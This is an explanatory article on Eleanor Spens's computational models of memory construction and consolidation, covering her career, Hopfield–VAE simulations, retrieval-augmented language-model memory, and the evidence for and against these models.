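# Eleanor Spens: research on memory as a generative model, and on chatbots and mental health

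## Spens's career and the memory research behind it

Eleanor Spens is a computational neuroscientist at the University of Oxford who studies memory. Computational neuroscientists write a theory of a brain function as a program, run it, and compare the output with what people or animals do. Spens's programs use the kinds of neural networks that generate pictures and text in current AI. Most of her programs model how a brain turns single experiences into general knowledge, and what happens to the memories of those experiences in the process. She also co-wrote a 2026 paper with eight others on how chatbots and their users can reinforce each other's false beliefs.

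### Career

Spens came to neuroscience from machine learning. According to a personal web page, Spens worked in machine learning in the UK Civil Service for a few years, then did a PhD with Neil Burgess at University College London (UCL), and is now a postdoctoral researcher in Tim Behrens's lab at Oxford.

The page has no dates, but some can be taken from publications. The earliest work by Spens found in searches is *Constructing Memory*, a 2022 workshop paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It contains the core idea of the PhD project, that a fast memory system in the hippocampus trains a slower network elsewhere in the brain. The full version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in January 2024. UCL's announcement of it, carried by Medical Xpress (2024), described Spens as a PhD student at the UCL Institute of Cognitive Neuroscience. Later that year, Spens and Burgess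 (2024) moved from single scenes to sequences of events in *Learning Sequence Models Through Consolidation*.

Spens had an Oxford affiliation by 2025, the year of Spens, Burgess and Behrens's *Modelling the Control of Offline Processing with Reinforcement Learning*. A University of Oxford (2026) notice for a seminar on 26 May 2026 lists "Dr Eleanor Spens" of the Nuffield Department of Clinical Neurosciences. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026), published in *Nature Communications* on 25 June 2026, lists the same department for Spens. Searches found no thesis record or date for the PhD, no record of earlier degrees, no name for the Civil Service department and no change of post since June 2026.

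Spens lists three current interests: how the brain builds a predictive model of its surroundings while offline (during rest or sleep, when it is not dealing with the outside world), how the frontal cortex forms useful abstractions, and how both relate to recent progress in AI. These interests fit the host lab. Behrens's group studies how brains learn and represent knowledge for flexible behaviour, according to the University of Oxford's *Timothy Behrens* page, and tests its computational models against recordings, brain chemistry and the effects of brain damage. Burgess brought a different background to the PhD, having since 2000 co-written models of how people recall and imagine places. In those models the same circuits are used for both recall and imagination, and Spens's doctoral work extends that idea from places to memory in general.

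### Remembering as reconstruction

Psychologists distinguish between episodic and semantic memory. Episodic memory is of particular events in one's own past, including when and where they happened, and semantic memory is general knowledge of facts and concepts. Remembering a day at the beach last August is episodic, while knowing that beaches have sand is semantic. Researchers tie the two kinds of memory to different parts of the brain. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, can store an experience after a single exposure. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns general patterns slowly, over many experiences.

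Most memory researchers now think that recalling an episodic memory means rebuilding the experience, partly from stored detail and partly from expectation, rather than playing back a recording. *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) starts from this view.

The best evidence for this comes from the mistakes people make. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported that people remember stories as closer to their own beliefs than the originals were. In a later, often repeated experiment, the Deese–Roediger–McDermott task, participants study a list of related words (nurse, sick, hospital and so on) and then often recall a word such as "doctor" that was never on it. In another experiment, participants who expected pictures from a certain category saw ambiguous sketches, and later drew them from memory as more like members of that category.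 A decaying recording would lose detail, but it would not gain words, and there would be no reason for it to drift toward the typical case.

Recalling an event and imagining one also engage similar brain circuits, and people with damage to the hippocampus and neighbouring regions have trouble both remembering old scenes and imagining new ones. This is weaker support on its own, because imagination might work by retrieving stored recordings and using parts of them. Together with the pattern of errors, it makes a single constructive process the simpler explanation.

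Psychologists call the expectations that fill the gaps schemas. A schema is a set of learned expectations about what a kind of scene or event contains. Spens and Burgess give the example of an office, where people expect desks and chairs. Psychologists disagree about how schemas differ from concepts. The 2024 paper treats a concept as a category, and a schema as the set of probabilities needed to rebuild an example of it. Schemas and memories influence each other, which Spens and Burgess describe in their 2026 paper using terms from the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. "Assimilation" means fitting a new memory to existing schemas, and "accommodation" means changing the schemas in response.

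Memory distortions grow over time and after sleep, which suggests that memories change long after the event. But in the list experiment, people falsely recall words almost immediately. A theory of memory therefore has to allow schemas to influence a memory as it is stored, and also explain why their influence grows later.

### Why old memories can outlast the hippocampus

In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described patients who had lost recent memories after surgery damaged the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. Such damage can cause anterograde amnesia, which is difficulty forming new memories, and retrograde amnesia, which is the loss of memories from before the damage. Retrograde amnesia often has a gradient, with memories from the last month lost while those from childhood remain.

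The usual explanation for the gradient is consolidation, the gradual process by which memories come to depend less on the hippocampus and more on the neocortex. Memories that have had years to consolidate survive the injury. If the hippocampus stored all memories permanently, the injury should erase childhood memories along with last month's. If it only handled new input, memories from last month should also survive.

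The pattern is roughly reversed in semantic dementia, a disease that erodes general knowledge, where patients lose memories of remote events more than recent ones. Spens and Burgess interpret this as consistent with damage to the neocortex, since recent memories can still rely on the hippocampus.

The clinical evidence is less consistent than this account suggests. How far back retrograde amnesia reaches varies a great deal between patients, partly depending on whether the damage is confined to the hippocampus or spreads into nearby areas. A patient may also be able to describe a childhood holiday correctly without being able to relive any of it, and a test that covers only facts would score that memory as intact.

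The leading candidate for how a memory could make the change is replay, the reactivation of stored experiences in the hippocampus during rest or sleep. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported in 1994 that patterns of hippocampal activity from waking experience recurred while rats slept. In studies published in 2009 and 2010, two groups disrupted the hippocampal activity around "ripples", the brief bursts during which much replay occurs, and found that the animals' spatial learning or memory got worse. Activity at those moments therefore matters for learning, but the experiments don't show what the neocortex receives from it, so a computational model has to include a hypothesis about that.

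Consolidation makes memories more abstract, which some researchers call semanticization, as well as changing where they are stored. The hippocampus seems to change during this process, so the abstraction may not come only from the neocortex keeping the gist. Sangyoon Ko and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that hippocampal circuits in mice reorganise over time in a way that supports more general memories. The Italian Society for Neuroscience (SINS) summarises the result in *Systems consolidation reorganizes hippocampal engram circuitry*. So a model in which the hippocampus holds a fixed original until the neocortex no longer depends on it is probably too simple.

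### Complementary learning systems and multiple trace theory

In her doctoral work, Spens tries to combine two older accounts of memory consolidation. One is the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set out in 1995, building on ideas David Marr had published in the early 1970s. On this theory, the hippocampus stores an event immediately and then replays it many times. Each replay slightly changes the connections in the neocortex, which gradually learns what many events have in common and can eventually work without the hippocampus.

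A single memory system that learned fast would be prone to interference. A neural network that changes its connections sharply to fit each new event tends to overwrite what it learned before, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Learning in small steps, with old and new events mixed together, avoids much of the damage. But an animal needs to remember a predator after one encounter, so a second, faster system has to store that event while the slower one learns gradually.

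Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch proposed multiple trace theory in 1997. They accept that the facts of an event can become independent of the hippocampus, but deny that vivid, detailed recall ever does. As Spens and Burgess describe the view, episodic and semantic information from the same event can exist in parallel, and the episodic information continues to depend on the hippocampus however old it is.

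Complementary learning systems and multiple trace theory predict different things about a hypothetical patient who loses the whole hippocampus at sixty and is asked about a wedding from when they were twenty-five. Both predict that the patient could name the town and the guests. Complementary learning systems predicts that the patient should also be able to recall the scene, because the neocortex has long since taken over the memory, while multiple trace theory predicts that only the facts should remain. Evidence from real patients hasn't settled the disagreement, because some reports describe preserved recollection of early life, others describe facts without any sense of reliving, and few patients have damage confined to one structure.

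Spens and Burgess present their 2024 model as an update to complementary learning systems that adopts the main claim of multiple trace theory. General knowledge develops in the neocortex, as McClelland and colleagues held, but turning that knowledge back into a sensory experience still requires the hippocampal region, which in their usage includes the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. The model reconciles the two theories by giving these regions different roles, and whether this works depends on the details of how its parts are connected. *GENESIS* (2025), which presents a rival model of how episodic and semantic memory interact, states at the outset that the field still lacks a unified computational framework for the main findings on both.

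### Generative models and language models

In both older theories, the neocortex learns "general patterns", which is vague. Spens and Burgess propose more precisely that the neocortex learns a generative model, which captures the statistical structure of its data and can produce new examples like them.

The plain-language post *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* also uses a day at the beach as an example. Suppose a program has a million photographs of beaches. Storing every pixel would be wasteful, because most of the pixels are predictable. Sand is at the bottom, sky is at the top, and the sea has a narrow range of colours. A short list of numbers for the weather, the height of the tide, the size of the crowd and the angle of the camera might describe most of the differences between pictures. These numbers are latent variables, the small set of hidden factors that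 a generative model uses to summarise an input.

If $z$ stands for the latent variables and $x$ for the picture, the model needs a probability distribution $p(z)$ over the factors to choose a plausible combination (overcast, low tide, few people). It also needs a distribution $p(x \mid z)$ over pictures given those factors to turn the combination into an image. The model learns the factors itself by trying to reproduce its training pictures and adjusting its connections to reduce the error. These factors need not match human words such as "tide", though changing the latent variables often changes the picture in a meaningful way.

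A program like this can do several things that look like memory. It can estimate $z$ from a photograph with one corner torn off, then produce the whole scene with something likely in the missing corner. It can also choose a new $z$ and produce a beach that nobody has visited, which resembles imagination. The latent variables also encode facts about the scene, so another program could use them to determine whether it was raining without reconstructing the image.

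It also makes the kind of mistake that people make, filling in the torn corner with ordinary sand even if the corner once showed an unusual sandcastle. *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* gives the sandcastle and the melody of an unfamiliar song as examples of detail that the concept "beach" cannot supply. To remember the sandcastle the next day, a brain has to store it somewhere else, at least for a while.

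A large language model is a generative model for text. Developers train it to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage is then the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

A trained model given "We spread our towels on the" assigns a high probability to "sand" and a low one to "ceiling". If the actual next word is something else, training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, to make that word a little more likely next time. To predict well across a very large body of text, the network has to learn grammar, facts about the world and how events usually unfold. To write, the model chooses a token, adds it to the passage and predicts again.

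A language model can draw on information in its weights or in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. The weights change slowly during training and hold general knowledge, such as what beaches are like. They probably do not hold the news that a particular friend lost a shoe last August, although language models can memorise specific passages, especially repeated ones. A user can put that news in the prompt, and the model can use it at once without any change to its weights. Spens and Burgess build their 2026 model on this difference. They compare the weights to semantic memory in the neocortex and the prompt to working memory, the limited amount of information that a person can hold in mind for a short time.

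## The 2024 model of how memories are built and consolidated

*Constructing Memory*, the 2022 workshop paper, introduced the two networks at the centre of the 2024 model. A modern Hopfield network, which stores a pattern after one exposure and can retrieve the whole pattern from a part, represents the hippocampus. A variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses inputs into latent variables and then reconstructs them, mostly represents the neocortex. The Hopfield network memorises a set of pictures and reproduces them when given random noise, and the VAE trains on these reproductions. Machine-learning researchers call this teacher–student learning because one network's outputs become another's training data.

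In 2022 Spens and Burgess ran this procedure separately on four sets of simple pictures, including handwritten digits and black-and-white scenes with simple objects. The trained VAE could complete a partial picture. A simple classifier given only the VAE's latent variables learned to name object shapes from very few labelled examples, and did better than a network trained on the pictures themselves. But the Hopfield network stored every picture in full, so existing knowledge did not influence a memory until consolidation. *Constructing Memory* left that problem to future work, and the 2024 paper addresses it.

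### One-shot storage and replay

To the Hopfield network, a picture is a long list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Storing a picture means adding its list as a new column to a matrix $X$, which takes a single exposure and no gradual training. Retrieval starts from a cue $\xi$, such as a damaged copy of the picture, and follows a rule from Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*:

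$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^{T}\xi)$$

The product $X^{T}\xi$ gives each stored pattern a similarity score by multiplying its elements by the corresponding elements of the cue and adding the results. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The new state is the weighted average of the stored patterns, and $\beta$ controls how much the best match dominates.

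Suppose the network has stored $(1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$, and the cue is $(1,0,-1)$, with the middle element missing. The scores are 2 and −2. With $\beta=1$, the weights are $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{-2})\approx 0.98$ and about 0.02, so the new state is roughly $(0.96, 0.96, -0.96)$, and the missing element is close to its stored value of 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the weights would be about 0.60 and 0.40, and the missing element would be only about 0.2.

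Spens and Burgess set $\beta$ to 20, which keeps individual memories separate. At lower values the network can settle on a blend of several similar patterns, which Ramsauer and colleagues call a metastable state. They also show that the retrieval rule is equivalent to attention, the operation a language model uses to weigh the earlier words in a passage.

The formula does not describe neurons. For that, Spens and Burgess rely on Krotov and Hopfield (2020). *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* describes a network with feature units and memory units. Feature units represent the contents of an event. A memory unit binds the features of one event together, and the stored pattern is the strengths of its connections to those feature units. When a cue activates some of the feature units, they activate the memory unit, which activates the rest.

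This is only loosely biological. Krotov and Hopfield count a network as biologically plausible if each connection joins just two neurons, but they acknowledge that their network also needs connections to be equally strong in both directions, which real synapses don't guarantee. It also needs at least one memory unit per memory, so storing 10,000 pictures takes at least 10,000 units.

To simulate replay, Spens and Burgess stored 10,000 pictures from Shapes3D, a dataset of coloured objects in simple rooms, then gave the network random pixel values 10,000 times. It almost always settled on a stored picture. They suggest this noise could correspond to random brain activity during sleep. They didn't test how evenly replay covered the stored pictures. If every draw were uniform and independent, about 37% of the pictures would never come up, and the VAE would have to reconstruct those from what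 it had learned about similar scenes.

### Training the generative network

The VAE has an encoder and a decoder. For a replayed picture $x$, the encoder produces a probability distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over the latent variables. The program draws a value of $z$ from this distribution, and the decoder turns it into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training reduces a loss with two terms, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, derived as a way to fit a generative model when exact calculation is impossible:

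$$\text{loss} = \text{error}(x,\hat{x}) + D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The reconstruction error here is the average absolute difference between the original and reconstructed pixels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior $p(z)$, a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. For a single latent variable with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. The divergence is 0 when the encoder's distribution matches the prior, and 2 when the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is still 1.

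Without the divergence term, the encoder could scatter the pictures across the space of latent variables and leave gaps that decode into nonsense. The term pulls them together, so that a value chosen from the prior usually decodes into a plausible scene. It also makes the encoder less likely to keep details that belong to only one picture. The main simulations compress each 64-by-64-pixel picture into 20 latent variables.

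After training, decoding the latent variables into a picture represents reliving an event, and reading facts directly from them represents semantic memory. Spens and Burgess propose three sites for the latent variables: the entorhinal cortex, the medial prefrontal cortex, and the front and side of the temporal lobe. Several generative networks could learn from the same replay, each suited to a different task. But every decoder runs through the hippocampal region back to the sensory cortex. The model uses this wiring to combine complementary learning systems with multiple trace theory.

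### Storing the surprising parts in detail

In the model described so far, schemas distort a memory only after the VAE has learned to reconstruct it. But people falsely recall words within minutes, so Spens and Burgess built an extended version in which schemas also affect storage.

In the paper's example, someone sees an unfamiliar animal in a forest. A forest schema predicts the trees and undergrowth, so there is little point in storing them in detail, but it doesn't predict the animal. The extended model passes the scene through the VAE and measures the reconstruction error at each pixel. It stores pixels with an error above a threshold unchanged in the Hopfield network. It stores the rest of the scene only as the VAE's latent variables, which represent concepts such as "forest". One memory unit binds the concepts and the surprising pixels.

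At recall, a partial cue retrieves both the concepts and the stored pixels. The VAE decodes the concepts into a typical forest, and the system pastes the animal's pixels on top. Everything except the animal is therefore a reconstruction, even a minute after the event.

The threshold controls how much detail the memory keeps. At zero, the system stores every pixel that the VAE gets wrong, and recall is exact. As the threshold rises, the system stores fewer pixels, and recall moves towards the typical scene. Spens and Burgess pasted white squares onto Shapes3D pictures as the novel element and tested 100 of these pictures at five thresholds. Each increase led to fewer stored pixels and larger errors. This trend follows from the design, so the simulation mainly shows how much accuracy the system loses by storing less.

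They suggest that the brain might adjust the threshold, for example lowering it for emotional events, so that people store traumatic memories in more sensory detail and with less context. The simulations don't test this hypothesis, which is left to experiments.

In the extended model, the VAE's latent variables change their meaning as it learns, so a code stored in the hippocampus may later decode into a slightly different scene. Spens and Burgess expect that the hippocampus stores more stable concepts derived from the latent variables, perhaps anchored by language. Their program copies the latent variables directly, but avoids the problem by using a VAE that has already finished training.

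### Facts, imagination and inference

To test semantic memory, Spens and Burgess trained a new classifier after each of the 50 passes through the replayed pictures. Each classifier learned from 200 labelled examples to name the shape of the central object from the latent variables. Accuracy on new pictures rose almost without interruption over the passes (a rank correlation of 0.997 with training time). The VAE was not trained to identify shapes, so it learned about them as a by-product of learning to reconstruct pictures.

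Spens and Burgess connect the curve to the gradient in retrograde amnesia. The connection is indirect, because all 10,000 pictures were the same age at any point. A more direct test would be to store some pictures early and others late, damage the system, and compare the two groups.

For imagination, the program samples latent variables from a category, such as scenes with spheres, and decodes them. It can also move in steps between the codes of two real pictures and decode the points in between. Inference uses arithmetic on the codes:

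$$z_{\text{new}} = z_A + (z_B - z_C)$$

If picture C shows a red cylinder and picture B a blue cube, the difference between their codes, $z_B - z_C$, represents the change from C to B. Adding this difference to the code of another scene with a red cylinder, A, and decoding the result gives a version of A with a blue cube. This is a simple model of analogies of the form "what is to A as B is to C?" Spens and Burgess illustrate it with four equations but don't give a success rate, so the examples show that the operation can work on simple scenes but give little evidence of how reliably it does.

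### Simulated memory errors

The clearest test of drift towards the typical case uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Spens and Burgess stored 10,000 digits in a Hopfield network, trained a VAE on 10,000 replayed ones, and compared new digits with the VAE's reconstructions of them. The training used no digit labels, but the recalled 7s resembled each other more than the original 7s did, and the same was true of the other digits.

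The reported statistic is very large ($t=60.5$), but the test counts 7,840 single-pixel measurements of variation as separate observations, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent. The effect size of about 0.68 standard deviations is more informative. Blurring could also reduce the variation at each pixel, so the tighter clusters that the recalled digits formed in the latent space are better evidence that they had become more typical.

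People make a similar error with scenes. They often remember a close-up photograph as having a wider view than it had (boundary extension), and may remember a distant view as narrower (boundary contraction), although psychologists dispute how general the pattern is. Spens and Burgess zoomed in and out of Shapes3D scenes that the VAE had not seen, with 200 pictures at each zoom level. The VAE shrank the central object in close-ups and enlarged it in distant views, pulling both towards the usual distance. They compared this with human results from a different measure, in which people judged whether an identical picture looked closer or further away than the one they remembered. This means that only the directions of the effects can be compared, not their sizes.

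The extended model also reproduces errors that appear soon after the event. In one simulation, the program stored the same blurred shape with either the concept "cube" or the concept "sphere", and later recalled the shape as more like that concept. This result is similar to that of the experiment with ambiguous sketches.

To model the Deese–Roediger–McDermott task, Spens and Burgess trained a VAE on simple stories, which stood in for background knowledge. Each story was represented by how often it used each of 4,206 words. They stored each of 20 experimental word lists as a latent code plus a unique label for the occasion. Given the label, the system retrieved the code and decoded it into words. It often recalled the lure, the related word that was never on the list, because a code that produces "nurse" and "sick" tends to produce "doctor" as well. It also forgot some words and added others,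 such as "vet".

Longer lists made recall of the lure more likely, as they do in people. This is perhaps the most persuasive simulation, since the effect was not an obvious consequence of the design. Word counts ignore order, though, so the system can't reproduce the effects of a word's position in the list.

### Brain damage

Spens and Burgess infer the effects of brain damage mostly from how the model's parts are connected. They support this reasoning with the result that facts can be read from latent variables without the decoder. They did not run a separate simulation for each kind of patient.

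| Damaged part | Lost | Spared | Similar condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopfield network | New memories, and recent ones not yet consolidated | Reconstruction of fully consolidated events | Amnesia for new events, with early memories intact |
| Decoder through the hippocampal region | Reliving events of any age | Facts held in prefrontal or temporal cortex | Patients who can describe their past without reliving it |
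| Generative network | General knowledge and older events | Recent events | Semantic dementia |

The model has so many parts that it can account for both patients who relive their childhood and patients who can't, depending on where the damage is. This could be correct, since such patients do have different injuries. But a case supports the model only if researchers first locate the damage and then predict the memory loss from it.

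Some of the paper's predictions are better tests. People with hippocampal damage are already known to show less boundary extension than healthy people. Spens and Burgess predict that they should also be less likely to remember an object seen from an unusual angle as if they had seen it from a normal one. They also propose teaching healthy participants pictures generated from known latent variables and scanning the participants' brains over time. Activity in the association cortex, which combines information from the senses, should come to reflect those variables, and this change should go along with more distortion in memory.

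### What the simulations leave out

The 2024 model does not include forgetting in the hippocampus. Spens and Burgess argue that once the VAE can reconstruct an event, the event's hippocampal trace is unnecessary and its space can be used for new memories. They did not simulate decay, deletion or any limit on storage, so the claim that this division of labour is efficient remains untested. Its efficiency may also depend on how storage is measured. On Krotov and Hopfield's reading, a memory with fewer stored pixels needs fewer active connections but still takes up a memory unit.

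The model also learns from one fixed dataset, whereas people keep having new experiences. New training could overwrite what the VAE had already learned, which is the interference that a separate hippocampus was supposed to prevent. Spens and Burgess suggest that the VAE could train on its own outputs along with replayed memories, as other researchers' models do.

Spens and Burgess call their use of VAEs illustrative, and expect other generative models with latent variables to behave similarly. VAEs learn by backpropagation, which sends error signals back through every layer in a way that neurons probably can't. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about the brain's learning rule. They support the broader claim that a system that compresses its experiences in order to reconstruct them will make mistakes like those of human memory. The simulations match human data mostly in pattern,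 such as the direction of errors or a curve that rises with list length.

### The hippocampus as the generative model

In *The hippocampus as a generative model*, Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026) give the hippocampus a larger role than the 2024 model does. They place it at the top of a generative model that spans the cortex, where it infers the hidden causes of what an animal senses and produces new examples from them.

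Some of their evidence comes from "splitter cells". As a rat runs up the stem of a T-shaped maze, these hippocampal cells fire differently depending on whether it is about to turn left or right, even though it is in the same place. A record of sensory input alone wouldn't contain that difference. Nalluru and colleagues also cite studies in which rodents' hippocampal replay during ripples represented paths that the animals had never taken, including shortcuts to a reward.

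This is a problem for Spens and Burgess's simulation of replay, because with $\beta$ at 20, the Hopfield network returns pictures it has stored and can't join two of them into a new path. It also retrieves memories roughly at random, whereas in one of the studies Nalluru and colleagues describe, replay favoured places where the animal had found rewards and places it had not visited recently. Spens and Burgess mention that reward may influence replay, but they leave this influence out of the program.

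The two accounts overlap. Nalluru and colleagues cite the 2024 model in support of their view, and the model's decoder runs through the hippocampal region. If the VAE also generated material for replay, as Spens and Burgess suggest it might, the system could produce unfamiliar events. The remaining disagreement would be about which circuit generates the material.

Nalluru and colleagues predict that experimentally silencing the medial entorhinal cortex during ripples would allow replay to include implausible sequences. Their article contains no new data or simulations. The basic 2024 model doesn't need the medial entorhinal cortex to guide replay in this way, because it replays only real events.

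### Memories that lose detail inside the hippocampus

The 2025 *Nature* study by Sangyoon Ko and colleagues bears on a different assumption, that the hippocampal copy of a memory stays the same while the neocortex learns. The researchers gave mice a shock in one enclosure and permanently tagged the hippocampal neurons that were active at the time. According to SINS, those neurons later also became active in similar enclosures, and the mice became afraid there too. The wiring between the tagged cells had changed, with less inhibition on one pathway and more connections on another. Preventing the birth of new neurons in the hippocampus kept the memories precise, and increasing it made them generalise sooner.

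In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Neurogenesis-dependent transformation of hippocampal memory traces during systems consolidation*, Golbabaei, Coelho and colleagues (2025) separated the roles of the hippocampus and cortex more directly. They tagged neurons that were active while a mouse explored enclosure A, in either the hippocampus or the prelimbic cortex, a frontal area. Two days later they reactivated the tagged cells with light while giving the mouse a shock in enclosure C. The mouse had never received a shock in A, so any fear of A had to come from pairing the reactivated cells with the shock.

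With hippocampal cells, mice tested two days later froze more in A than in an unfamiliar enclosure B, but after 14 days they froze in both. With cortical cells, they froze in both from the start. Irradiation that cut the production of new hippocampal neurons by about 80% kept the hippocampal memory specific to A at 14 days and did not affect the cortical one.

In the 2024 model, a memory becomes more general because the VAE gradually takes over, while the patterns in the Hopfield network stay fixed. The mouse results suggest that the hippocampal patterns, or the way the brain retrieves them, also change. The model's existing equations could represent this by lowering $\beta$ over time, so that similar memories start to blend. But Spens and Burgess keep $\beta$ constant, and their model has no counterpart to new neurons.

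The cortical result raises a different problem for the model, in which the neocortex eventually learns an event's details. The cortical memories in these mice were no more specific after two weeks than at the beginning. However, Golbabaei and colleagues note that consolidation in rodents probably takes longer than that, that their tagging method fades at about two weeks, and that activating cells in one region probably engaged the other too.

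Not everyone places the loss of detail in the hippocampus. In *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory*, Park and Kaang (2026) report that researchers usually attribute generalised fear to the spread of memory traces from the hippocampus to the cortex, an explanation closer to the 2024 model. They also review evidence that the hippocampus stays involved in old memories. In one study, suppressing a hippocampal area called CA1 impaired memories more than six months old, but in others, damage to the hippocampus more than a week after training did not affect the animals' fear.

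The six-month result doesn't show whether the hippocampus still stores the event. Spens and Burgess would expect an impairment even if the original trace were gone, because the neocortex would still need the hippocampal region to turn its latent variables back into an experience.

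## Models of stories, problem solving and offline learning, 2024 to 2026

The 2024 model stores and reconstructs single pictures, but real experience comes in sequences, and much of the value of general knowledge is in predicting what will happen next. Spens and Burgess began to model sequences in *Learning Sequence Models Through Consolidation*, written for a 2024 workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They replaced the VAE with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained it to predict the next item in replayed sequences. GPT-2 memorised stories, though it distorted them towards their gist, and learned to make simple inferences about places and relationships. The paper also explored retrieval-augmented generation as a model of how the hippocampus and neocortex work together, an idea that became central to the 2026 paper.

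### Memory as retrieval-augmented generation

Machine-learning researchers introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in 2020 to give language models facts that were missing from their training data. A RAG system stores documents outside the model, each with a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the system finds the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers using both the documents and what it learned in training.

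In the 2026 model, the external store corresponds to the hippocampus and the language model to the neocortex. Unlike ordinary RAG, Spens and Burgess's system compresses each memory before storing it, and later trains the language model on the stored memories to represent consolidation.

The language model is Mistral 7B, which has about seven billion parameters. To store a story, the program turns it into a vector, and a small additional network called xRAG converts this into a form that Mistral can read. This "gist vector" represents the whole story but takes up only one token in the prompt.

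The program then looks for details that the gist doesn't predict. It splits the story into phrases at sentence ends, commas and conjunctions, and ranks them by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text. For a phrase with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_N$ and a gist vector $g$, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid g,w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

The perplexity is 2 if Mistral gives each token a probability of 1/2, and 100 if it gives each a probability of 1/100. The hippocampus stores the gist vector and the few phrases with the highest perplexity.

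One of the stories is about a girl's trip to an aquarium, and its most surprising phrase is that she took a nap on the way. At recall, Mistral receives the gist vector, the phrase about the nap and the question of what happened. It produces roughly the right story, but adds that the girl's favourite part was the shark tank, which is not in the original.

Two Hopfield networks represent the hippocampus. One completes a gist vector from a cue, and the other retrieves the surprising phrases by using each character to find the next. The same letter occurs in many places, so each stored state also includes a fading trace of the characters before it. Retrieval was nearly perfect with the chosen settings, and most of the simulations skip the networks and use the stored material directly. The errors in the results therefore come from compression and from Mistral.

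Spens and Burgess compared five ways of remembering 500 short stories: imagining a continuation with no stored memory, storing only the gist, storing the gist with one surprising phrase, storing the gist with three, and storing the full text. Adding surprising phrases to the gist was a compromise between a small memory and an accurate one. They measured accuracy by the similarity between vectors of the original and recalled stories, which captures the overall meaning but could miss a wrong fact.

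They measured size in tokens, which makes the gist look very small. This is reasonable for a Hopfield network, where every stored state needs its own memory unit. But the gist vector consists of thousands of numbers, while a token of ordinary text is one choice from a fixed vocabulary. Measured in bits, the gist of a five-sentence story could take more space than the story itself.

### Jane's first day at work

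To simulate consolidation, Spens and Burgess had Mistral reconstruct the 500 stories from their gist vectors, then trained it on these reconstructions. They left out the surprising phrases here to make the results easier to interpret. To simulate forgetting, they went on training Mistral on new stories, 50 at a time, with no reminders of the old ones. The paper follows one randomly chosen story through the whole process:

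| Stage | What happens to Jane |
| --- | --- |
| Original | She is nervous about a new job, oversleeps, arrives an hour late and makes a poor impression |
| Recall from the gist vector | She oversleeps, misses her alarm, gets lost looking for the office and arrives flustered |
| Early consolidation | She is excited, works hard to learn new skills and worries about mistakes |
| Late consolidation | She is excited, but oversleeps, misses her alarm and has trouble finding the office |
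| Early forgetting | The job is a promotion that she earned through long hours |
| Late forgetting | She is saving up to buy a house |

From early consolidation onwards, Mistral works without the hippocampus. Its cue is the first line of the story, which always includes the fact that Jane has a new job.

In the original story, Jane had no trouble finding the office. Mistral added that detail when it first reconstructed the story, and then learned it as part of the event. Spens and Burgess describe consolidation as an "approximation of an approximation" because the neocortex learns an imperfect copy of a memory that was already incomplete.

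Mistral also learned facts from the stories. Before consolidation, it answered that traffic had made Jane late, and afterwards that she had overslept. Its score rose on 50 such questions, where an answer counted as correct if it was closer in meaning to the right answer than to either of two wrong ones. Random guessing would score about a third.

Simulating forgetting is an advance on the 2024 model, but Spens and Burgess acknowledge that Mistral's memories fade faster than people's do. They suggest that the brain protects old knowledge in ways that language models don't. Their simulations still leave out the loss of the hippocampal copy.

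### Comparisons with human memory

To see how human memories change, Spens and Burgess used HIPPOCORPUS, a collection of 2,779 written accounts of events in people's lives, with 1,319 retellings from months later. They had another language model, GPT-4o mini, score each text for how concrete, detailed and specific it was. The retellings scored lower on all three. Mistral's stories also scored lower when recalled from the gist than in the original, and lower still after consolidation. The differences remained when Spens and Burgess controlled for length.

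In a second dataset, people retold one of four stories immediately after hearing it. Their 458 retellings were also less concrete, detailed and specific than the originals, and used more common words, as Mistral's did.

Some of the drop between the original stories and Mistral's first recall may just be due to Mistral's style, because people wrote the originals. The further drop after consolidation is better evidence, since Mistral wrote the recalled versions both before and after it.

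A more controlled test used "The War of the Ghosts", the story that Bartlett had his students recall. Spens and Burgess trained five copies of Mistral, each on 1,000 Wikipedia articles about a different subject: nature, health, sport, politics or the universe. They then trained each copy on the original story, without compressing it, so that any distortion would come from consolidation.

Each copy's recalled stories moved towards the subject it had been trained on. In the health version, a doctor bandaged the wounded man. In the sport version, the men played football. In the politics version, they were "acquitted of the charge", which suggests a court was involved. These examples come from a setting that makes Mistral choose unlikely words more often, but some distortion remained when it always chose the most likely word. This much-reprinted story was probably in Mistral's original training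 data, whereas Bartlett's students hadn't read it before, but that can't explain the differences between the copies, because they had the same earlier training.

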